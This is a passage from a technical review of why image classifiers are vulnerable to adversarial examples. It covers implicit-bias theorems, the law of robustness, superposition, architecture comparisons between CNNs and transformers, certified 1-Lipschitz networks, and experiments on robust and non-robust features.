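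Their theorem covers every network that meets the conditions, whatever its width and starting weights. If there are m training points and both labels are reasonably common, a single change of length about √(d/m), ignoring constants, flips the network's label for every training point, with the sign of the change depending on the point's label. The change depends only on the training data, so it works against every network of this type that training could produce. This may explain why attacks transfer between networks. The random-weight theorems don't explain transfer, because in them the direction of the attack depends on each network's own weights.

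The theorem's assumptions are narrow. They require training points to be nearly perpendicular, which real photographs are not. Even for random points with 150,528 coordinates, the condition allows only a few dozen training points. An extension allows larger data sets and requires only the points whose output is exactly at the limit of 1 to meet the condition.

In experiments by Vardi and colleagues with up to 1,000 inputs and about 32,000 training points, one small change still flipped the classification of at least 92% of the points. Increasing the width from 100 neurons to 8,000 made almost no difference, so width was not the cause. But the labels were random, so there was no pattern to generalise, and the networks were trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much lower than engineers normally go.

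*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) uses clusters of similar points instead of single points, which is closer to real classification. A new example from a cluster is much more similar to that cluster's training points than to any others, so the trained network labels it correctly. Training again leads to a fragile network, although a robust one exists.

In the worked example, if each of k clusters is narrow enough to treat as a single point, the adversary can move an example slightly towards every cluster with the other label. The total change needed is about 2.83/√k of the example's length. This is 9% for 1,000 clusters but 89% for ten, so the mechanism matters only when the data contain many distinct clusters.

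The activation function matters as well. For similar clustered data, Min and Vidal (2024) proved in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that gradient flow finds a robust network if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the ordinary one. The worked example gives some intuition for this. Cubing each neuron's output leaves the value of 1 on its own training point unchanged, but it reduces the combined effect of the 5,000 negative neurons from 2 to less than a millionth, because small overlaps become far smaller when cubed.

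These theorems are the strongest case against blaming the objective alone. The robust and the fragile network can both bring the ordinary loss as close to zero as desired, and the learning algorithm and the ReLU together determine which one training produces. But the proofs do not rule out changing the objective as a remedy, because the ordinary loss does not itself determine which network results.

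### How many parameters smoothness needs

The law of robustness is a theorem relating a network's size to its Lipschitz constant L, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small, the network is smooth, meaning that a small change to the input cannot change the output much.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n examples with noisy labels and d inputs each. Fitting here means that the training error is below the noise level, so the function has memorised some of the noise. For inputs of length about 1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

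L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

A counting argument explains the formula. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, as with high-dimensional Gaussian data. The chance that one fixed function matches one random label is then about e^(−d/L²), and the chance of matching n labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of these to match all n labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

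The next table applies the formula to three image sets and a network of 25 million parameters. The last column gives a bound that holds without assuming isoperimetry.

| Image set | Training images (n) | Values per image (d) | nd | √(nd/p) | n^(1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 1.4 | 1.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 2.5 | 1.004 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 193 billion | 88 | 1.0001 |

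Taken literally, the formula implies that a network would need about 193 billion parameters to fit noisy labels on ImageNet smoothly. That is probably too high, because the figure is proportional to d, and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values.

The bound in the last column, from Wu and colleagues (2023), holds for any data within a bounded region. It barely changes between image sets and does not involve the number of parameters. The case for attributing vulnerability to network size therefore depends heavily on whether real images satisfy something like isoperimetry.

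More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up a question that Bubeck and Sellke had left open, namely how the law relates to performance on new inputs under attack. They start with the gap between a function's worst-case squared error on new inputs and on its training inputs, when an adversary can move each input by up to ρ. If the labels have noise variance σ² and the training error without an attack is R, then

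gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

For example, suppose σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and the function fits its training labels perfectly. Its worst-case training error is then at most 0.01, but its worst-case error on new inputs is at least 0.25. So a smooth function can look robust in training and still do badly on new inputs. Here, though, the high error on new inputs comes from label noise and would be nearly as large without an adversary.

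More and colleagues then derive limits on L from this gap. Across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the n^(1/d) bound. Among functions with small worst-case error, the limit also depends on ρ and on how small the error is. Neither result includes the number of parameters, which they note enters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. Their proofs use squared error, whereas image classifiers are usually trained with a different loss.

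Where its assumptions hold, the law places the cause in a network's size rather than its design, since it applies to nearly any family of functions with p parameters. Its conclusion does not apply to trained networks that do not fit the noise in their labels. The law also gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. A large enough network can be smooth, but training may not make it so, as the width experiments of Vardi and colleagues illustrate. Because L measures the steepest change anywhere, a network with a large L may still be stable around most of the inputs it receives.

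### More features than dimensions

A network can also have more features to represent than a layer has dimensions. Interpretability researchers often treat a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few overlapping features are then active at once.

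An adversary can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. Raising one of the others by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the first feature's reading, which the network can learn to ignore. Raising all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if the first feature were present. Random changes of the same size, some up and some down, would typically add about 0.14.

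Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small models that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, with each feature present from 100% down to 10% of the time. They then attacked each model by changing its inputs by 10% of the average input length. Sparser data led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

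They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity. The ordinary models had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust ones. But the robust models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the way the features overlap probably matters too.

Gorton and Lewis kept the number of dimensions in these small models fixed and varied the sparsity of the data and, in the second test, the training method. Vulnerability therefore changed with the training distribution and the loss while the architecture and size stayed the same. Their explanation also involves the objective, since they suggest that ordinary training keeps the average overlap low and adversarial training keeps the worst-case overlap low. Testing the effect of size would require giving the same 100 features more dimensions.

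For evidence from a real network, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a CNN for photographs, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

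A strong multi-step attack also increased the average number of features an image activated, from 126 to 351 in the last layer examined. A weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could show only that robust training is associated with less superposition, not that less superposition makes the network robust. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, the drop in superposition could be a by-product of robust training rather than the reason it works, because a network that learns to ignore those features has fewer features to store.

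## Image classifiers with the architecture changed

The theorems allow architecture to matter but do not show how much it matters for real photographs. Experiments can measure this by swapping the network while keeping the training as similar as possible. Most compare CNNs with ViTs, because the two process images very differently.

### Early claims for transformers

In 2021 several groups reported that ViTs resist attack better than CNNs. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their main attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a set limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. When PGD could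 change each value by at most 0.3, ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, misclassified 86.3% of images, while a ViT trained on the same photographs misclassified 68.3%. With a limit of 3, the figures were 100% and 99.5%.

Benz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out causes other than the architecture. The ViT had about 86 million weights and ResNet-50 had about 25 million. Public networks also differ in how long they were trained and which versions of the images they were trained on.

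The same researchers tried a much simpler task. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network, each with just under five million weights, to tell one image of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. One attack needed an alteration of length 12.6 to fool the CNN, against 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The alteration for the CNN repeated stripes across the whole image, whereas the one for the fully connected network put a single stripe in the centre. The CNN applies the same filters at every position, so a faint stripe anywhere counts as evidence, which may make the network easier to fool. The experiment used only two training images, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

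Attacks also transferred poorly between the two types of network. Alterations made for a smaller CNN, ResNet-18, fooled ResNet-50 on 81.6% of images but the ViT on only 18.2%. Changing the architecture therefore changes which alterations work. PGD aimed at the ViT itself still fooled it on almost every image, so the poor transfer doesn't show that the ViT has fewer weaknesses.

### What happens when size and training match

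Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the early comparisons were unfair. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million weights, and trained each for 100 passes over ImageNet. Both classified about 77% of unaltered images correctly. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S had 22.1% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At the standard ImageNet limit of four steps (4/255), both had 0%.

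Both networks needed adversarial training to withstand the larger attack. The transformer, DeiT-S, then reached 35.5% robust accuracy, and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. But DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU activation function. When Bai and colleagues put GELUs into ResNet-50, its robust accuracy also rose to 35.5%.

They describe this as giving the CNN part of the transformer's training recipe. But an activation function is part of the network, so the nine-point gain is better attributed to a change in architecture. The result shows that a CNN can match a transformer without attention, but not that architecture is irrelevant.

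Another of their experiments does isolate the effect of training. The attacker placed four textured patches on each image, covering at most a tenth of it, and neither network had adversarial training. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the patched images correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained on heavily distorted photographs, including some made with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 49.1% without changing its architecture.

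Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment in *Robust ART* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 49 designs under what they call aligned settings and found that transformers were the most robust to adversarial attack, followed by MLP-Mixers and then CNNs. An MLP-Mixer splits an image into squares, as a ViT does, but combines them using fixed weights instead of attention. The next table compares the two studies' settings for ordinary training.

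| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One ViT and one CNN | 49 designs of several types |
| Size | Nearly equal | Varied, with comparisons at similar sizes |
| Length of training | 100 passes | 100 passes |
| Distortion of training images | Heavy for the ViT, light for the CNN | Light for all |
| Update rule | AdamW for the ViT, SGD for the CNN | AdamW for ViTs and Mixers, SGD for CNNs |
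| Ordinary accuracy | 76.8% (DeiT-S), 76.9% (ResNet-50) | 66.7% (ViT-B/16), 76.3% (ResNet-50) |

The two sets of measurements are compatible. The ordinarily trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues also led under the smallest attack, and the robustness that Tang and colleagues found in ViT-B/16 disappeared as the attacks grew. Counting the worst result from several attacks, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% at the smallest attack size (half a brightness step, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value), 0.06% at the middle size and 0% at the largest. Against PGD, DeiTs did better than ResNeXts, a family of CNNs, at half a step but worse at two steps. Bai and colleagues based their claim of equality on adversarially trained networks at four steps, while Tang and colleagues based their ranking on ordinarily trained networks, which differ measurably only under very small attacks.

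Neither study held training completely fixed, and it is hard to see how one could. Transformers often fail to train with SGD, the usual update rule for CNNs, so Tang and colleagues gave them AdamW. Switching to AdamW raised one small CNN's score against PGD from 11.4% to 21.6% but generally made ResNets less robust. Training every network on lightly distorted images also lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on unaltered photographs, which would have been 75.1% with its usual recipe. But the usual recipe reduced its score under the smallest attacks from 22.3% to 18.7%, so part of its apparent robustness came from a recipe that engineers would not normally use for it.

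The design made a difference among CNNs too. WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 were almost the same size and had almost the same ordinary accuracy, but scored 36.6% and 23.7% against PGD at half a step. These results support the claim that architecture affects how vulnerable a network is, but not that it causes the vulnerability, because no design in the study stayed robust under ordinary training once the attacks reached the usual size.

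### Comparing networks that all had adversarial training

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained four architectures, each with 22 to 29 million weights, using two recipes. Both used adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The usual recipe for transformers distorts the training images heavily. The light recipe distorts them only slightly, strengthens the adversary gradually over the first ten passes through the data and, for three of the four architectures, penalises large weights ten times as strongly. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

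| Network | Type | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 0.1% (training failed) | 44.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Transformer-style network | 34.1% | 34.7% |

The four architectures rank in exactly the opposite order under the two training recipes. A laboratory that tried only the usual recipe would have picked PoolFormer-M12 as the most robust design and rejected ConvNeXt-T, which is the most robust under the light recipe. The effect of architecture on robustness therefore depends on how the model is trained. The results also give no reason to think that attention is necessary for a high score, since ConvNeXt-T is a CNN.

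Debenedetti and colleagues also checked how well AutoAttack worked on a transformer, XCiT-S12. The network's robust accuracy fell steadily to about zero as they raised the perturbation limit to 16/255. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack found no failures that its other three attacks had missed. Neither result suggests that the network seemed robust merely because its gradients were masked.

The next table uses these figures and those of Bai and colleagues to compare the effects of architecture and training at the same attack size. Every figure is robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

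| What changed | What stayed the same | Lowest and highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 or DeiT-S | Ordinary training | 0% and 0% | 0 |
| The four designs above | Light recipe, with one exception for PoolFormer-M12 | 34.7% and 44.4% | 9.7 |
| ReLU or GELU | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 26.4% and 35.5% | 9.1 |
| Usual or light recipe | XCiT-S12, adversarial training | 28.7% and 41.8% | 13.1 |
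| Ordinary or adversarial training | DeiT-S | 0% and 35.5% | 35.5 |

Adversarial training made by far the largest difference. Among adversarially trained models, changing the architecture mattered about as much as changing details of the training recipe. For XCiT-S12, reducing the distortion of the training images accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points.

These spreads depend on which networks and recipes the researchers tried. Four designs are a small sample, and Debenedetti and colleagues tuned the light recipe on a smaller version of XCiT, which may have favoured that family. Testing more designs or more recipes could produce a larger spread.

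The best architecture also depends on the images. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarially trained CNNs with Swin transformers, which apply attention within small windows of the image. On the small images of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, ResNet-50 scored 49.0% and Swin-Ti 44.0%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, Swin-Ti scored 71.8% and ResNet-50 61.0% at the same limit. On the full ImageNet dataset, a larger pair scored almost the same, 38.6% for the transformer and 38.1% for the CNN.

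Each type of network again had its own training recipe, and some details had large effects. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 reached 48.3% robust accuracy when the size of the gradient was capped, but without the cap it ended with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same cap made almost no difference to CNNs. Starting from weights pretrained on large sets of photographs, instead of random weights, raised the ViT's robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. An experimenter who left out either step could mistake a training failure for a weakness of the transformer.

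### Searching for a robust design

Researchers have also varied the parts of a single type of network. Huang and colleagues (2021) studied adversarially trained residual networks, the CNN family that includes ResNet-50. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) summarises their results as showing that a narrower and shallower last stage can improve robustness. Tang and colleagues sampled hundreds of ordinarily trained CNNs and found that a deeper last stage made them more robust. The networks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that advice about depth for one kind of training may not apply to the other.

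Valentim and colleagues argue that studies of adversarially trained networks obscure how much the architecture alone contributes. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design CNNs for CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The algorithm made random changes to layers, connections and training settings, then trained each candidate for at most 30 minutes. It kept candidates that did well on both unaltered images and images altered by a single gradient step. Each of the five runs started from NSGA-Net, a design produced by an earlier automated search, and evaluated 400 candidates.

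The researchers then trained the best new design and NSGA-Net for longer. The table shows the share of each network's correctly classified images that it still got right under attacks limited to 8/255.

| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One gradient step | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.1% | 40.4% |

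The new design's advantage under the weak attack almost vanished under the stronger one, and after adversarial training it did worse than the design it had evolved from. It has about eight times as many weights as NSGA-Net, and Valentim and colleagues suggest that the shared training settings suited the smaller network better. The new design kept its lead against attacks that limit the total length of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel value. After adversarial training it scored 71.0% against these attacks, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net.

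Valentim and colleagues chose the one-step attack partly because it is quick and partly because they expected a stronger attack to bring every ordinarily trained candidate's accuracy close to zero, leaving the algorithm no differences to select for. That expectation and the 0.13% result that followed count against the idea that moderately rearranging CNN layers would remove the vulnerability. However, the search covered only one broad family of networks, so it provides little evidence about very different designs.

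Other architectural defences add a component to an existing network, such as a denoiser that cleans the image before classification. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that denoisers, input transformations and detectors of unusual images often work against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken them. The denoising defence that Uesato and colleagues broke is one example.

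### Networks with a guaranteed limit on change

The strongest architectural defense is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output provably cannot change by more than its input does (its Lipschitz constant L is at most 1). The resulting guarantee does not depend on how good the attacker is, unlike a score measured under attack.

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. Its margin M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If an adversary changes the input by an alteration d of length |d|, the list of scores moves by a distance of at most L·|d|. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, L·|d|/√2 each. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·|d|, and the label cannot change as long as

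|d| < M / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certificate. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", with every other class lower. The margin is 0.7, so the certificate is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. An alteration of that length could at worst lower "cat" by 0.35 and raise "dog" by 0.35, leaving both at 1.75. Any shorter alteration leaves "cat" ahead. The certificate depends only on the scores, so computing it takes one run of the network and no search for attacks.

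A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown or large. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary CNN with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 can reduce it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network's prediction for the same image is certified against any change up to a length of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only about 0.34.

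Designers build such a network by controlling the Lipschitz constant of each layer. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so 50 layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of about 9,100, while 50 layers with a constant of 1 give a bound of 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the input without changing its length. The ReLU already has a constant of 1.

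Attention does not fit this scheme because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. The output can therefore change faster as the input values grow, and no finite L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built modified forms of attention with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of CNN-like networks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces both attention and convolution with shifts. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the values at each position, some of the results move one position up, down, left or right, and the matrix's inverse mixes them back. Another orthogonal matrix follows, and then a step that makes some of the values positive. The choice of shifts comes from a theorem in the paper. A filter that slides over a single layer of values and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances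 between inputs only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may also flip the sign of its values.

### How far the guarantee depends on the loss

A 1-Lipschitz network's certificate is only as large as its margin, which the architecture does not determine. Brau and colleagues write that such a network may be "certifiable but useless" if its training ignores the margin, because its certificates are correct but close to zero.

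The earlier example with two dogs at −3 and −2 and two cats at 0.4 and 2 shows why. Suppose two classifiers label an input x as a cat when their output is positive, and one outputs x while the other outputs x + 0.8. Both are 1-Lipschitz, have the same architecture and classify all four inputs correctly. With a single output, the certificate is the absolute value of that output. The first classifier's label for the cat at 0.4 is therefore guaranteed only against shifts smaller than 0.4, while the second classifier's labels for all four inputs are guaranteed against shifts smaller than 1.2. Counting errors on unaltered inputs cannot separate the two classifiers, but a hinge loss that penalises any certificate below 1 can, because it averages 0.15 for the first and 0 for the second.

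Training for real 1-Lipschitz networks uses the same idea. If the designer wants to certify alterations up to length ε, the hinge loss penalises every image whose margin is below √2·L·ε. In the cat and dog example, with a margin of 0.7, a target of ε = 0.4 gives no penalty, but a target of 1 requires a margin of 1.41, so the penalty is 0.71. Other losses subtract an offset from the correct class's score, so that this score must exceed the others by more. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) trains its 1-Lipschitz networks with a hinge-type loss and describes such losses as particularly effective for robustness.

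Training can impose even the constraint on L. Brau and colleagues distinguish three approaches, which put the constraint in the loss as a penalty, in the formula that produces each layer's weights, or in the update rule. A penalty usually brings L only close to the target, so strict guarantees need one of the other two. LipNeXt uses an update rule that keeps the matrices orthogonal as they change, except for small rounding errors, which it corrects periodically.

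Hu and colleagues report some of the best certified results so far. In the next table, certified accuracy is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies up to the stated length.

| Network | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
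| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Among the networks trained without extra images, AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Its loss may be part of the reason, because it includes a setting that increases certified accuracy for larger alterations but lowers ordinary accuracy.

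The clearest evidence that the guarantee depends on the training target comes from ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-weight LipNeXt design once for alterations of length 36/255 and once for length 1. The first reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at its target, and the second reached 41.0% and 22.4%. The architecture and its Lipschitz bound were the same, so the 16-point difference in ordinary accuracy came from the training settings. Both networks were also well below the 77% ordinary accuracy of the unconstrained ResNet-50 in Bai and colleagues' study.

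How a 1-Lipschitz network is built seems to matter less when the training data are the same. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier methods trained on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images, and their certified accuracies at 36/255 range only from 76.4% to 78.3%. An earlier version of one of them, Cayley, reached 61.4% without the extra images, but that version was also much smaller.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint itself need not prevent high accuracy. If two classes are at least 2r apart, as in the separation argument of Yang and colleagues, then half the difference between an input's distances to the two classes is a 1-Lipschitz function that certifies every member of both classes against perturbations of length up to r. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLUs and residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, so a large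 enough network could come close to this function. The theorem does not establish how large the network must be, or whether training on a limited set of images would find it.

The certified figures can't be compared with the AutoAttack scores, because the certificates limit the total length of an alteration, while those attacks limited the change to each pixel value. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an alteration about 1.74 long, roughly 12 times the 36/255 in the table. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 therefore doesn't guarantee any accuracy against the usual attack on CIFAR-10.

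A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, and errors in the software that computes the certificate can make it wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found serious flaws in the published code for GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images up to length 1.58, even though attacks within that length succeeded on a large share of them. Such errors can arise from a common shortcut for estimating L, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, its estimate of L is too small, which makes the certificate too large.

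## Image classifiers with the data or the loss changed

In the ImageNet comparisons, changing the architecture changed robust accuracy by about ten points among adversarially trained networks, but made no difference among ordinarily trained ones at the usual attack size. Other experiments keep the architecture fixed and change the images, the labels or the loss. Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10 to test their claim that ordinary images contain useful but fragile patterns.

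### Removing fragile features from the images

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues relied on a network that had already learned to ignore most of them. They built what I will call the robust set as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and record the activity of the network's last hidden layer. These numbers are the features on which the network bases its final decision.
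3. Pick another training image at random, say of a truck, and alter it in 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same activity in that layer.
4. Label the altered image "dog" and add it to the new set.

Because the starting image is random, whatever remains of the truck is uncorrelated with the label across the whole set. Only the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. The researchers built a control set in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks that limit the total length of the alteration.

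| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust set | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control set | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the robust set gave some robustness, whereas ordinary training on the original images gave almost none. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, take this as a counterexample to any claim that ResNets, the usual update rule or excess weights produce fragile classifiers regardless of the data. But they allow that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Other architectures trained on the two sets gave the same results, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

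This robustness nearly disappears when the attack can make larger changes to the image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on the robust set had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. With a limit of 8/255, it had 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

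The robust set also involves a change of loss, because a network trained with a robust loss determined what was kept in each image. The experiment shows that training on these images with an ordinary loss can produce some robustness, but it doesn't show that such images can be made without first using a robust loss.

### Labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful on their own by building a training set in which almost nothing else predicts the label. They trained an ordinary classifier, then added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 to each training image so that the classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and labelled the image with that class. To a person, one of these images might look like a normal picture of a cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

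| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random class for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because more than half of the ImageNet categories behind its nine animal classes are dogs, so a classifier that favours "dog" could score well just by doing so.

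The result shows that at least some adversarial examples change patterns that predict the right label on ordinary photographs. If the alterations exploited only accidents in one network's weights, a new network would learn nothing from them about real images.

The network trained on random labels could have learned from visible features, because an attack that pushes a cat towards "dog" may slightly strengthen visible dog features as well as fragile ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept this objection, which they call robust feature leakage, and say it was a main reason for the next-class version. In that version, every cat is labelled "deer", so a network that relied on visible features would call test cats deer and score close to zero. The network instead gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next-class label 16.2% of the time. When the alterations came from an adversarially trained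 classifier, the figures were 5.8% for the correct label and 65.5% for the next-class label.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues found the same effect in five sets of medical images (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026). Networks trained on altered, wrongly labelled images reached 59% on PathMNIST (11% by guessing) and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST (50% by guessing). But the targets were random, so leakage may account for part of these scores.

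### Fragile parts of meaningful patterns

Both constructions rest on the assumption that robust and fragile features can be separated. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by combining the two constructions. They trained networks on the wrongly labelled images, so that the networks learned mostly fragile features, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the features were separate, the networks should have done no better than chance, and those trained on next-class labels should have done worse than chance.

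On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, and those trained with a fixed swap of classes scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance. On the nine animal classes, the fixed-swap networks scored 22% to 24%, where the researchers put chance at 11%. They conclude that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and describe the two kinds of feature as entangled.

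The robust set may give so little protection because robust and fragile features are entangled. Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust set to build another set by the same procedure. The new images looked like those made from ordinary networks, which suggests that the network was using fragile features again. If robust features are partly made of fragile ones, editing the images cannot fully remove the fragile ones, and a loss that doesn't account for adversarial perturbations doesn't penalize the network for using them.

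### What shared attacks show about the cause

Fragile features in the data would also explain why attacks transfer between architectures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often alterations made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the next-class images were easier to fool with the transferred alterations. One would expect this if each architecture learns some of the fragile features that the ResNet-50 uses and can be attacked through them.

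The correlation is over five points, though, and the networks also shared a task, a kind of loss and a learning method, any of which could be the reason. The architectures differed in how much they learned from the same images, so architecture somewhat influences which fragile features a network uses.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, kept the images and changed the objective. Besides ordinary supervised training with labels, they used three self-supervised objectives, which need no labels:

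- Contrastive learning trains a network to give two distorted versions of one photograph similar internal representations, and different photographs different ones.
- Masked image modelling hides some squares of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

Each trained network was turned into a classifier by freezing its weights and training a single linear layer on top, using labels. Attacks transferred well between three different CNNs trained with supervision, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even though both were ResNets. Training the same type of network on the same images is therefore not enough to make attacks transfer well, which is evidence against the data alone being the cause.

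The contrastive and supervised networks differed in more than their objectives. The contrastive networks trained for 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10 and the supervised ones for 50, with different distortions of the images. The results also depended on the loss used in the attack. One classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary images, 70.3% under attacks that raised the contrastive loss, 33.2% under a simplified attack that only pushed the image's representation away from its original value, and 0.8% under an attack on the classification loss. So part of what looks like poor transfer between objectives comes from the details of the attacker's loss.

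Springer and colleagues found that alterations made for a slightly robust network fooled ordinary networks more often than alterations made for an ordinary one, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. If the most fragile features were also the most widely shared, the alterations made for the ordinary network should have worked better.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

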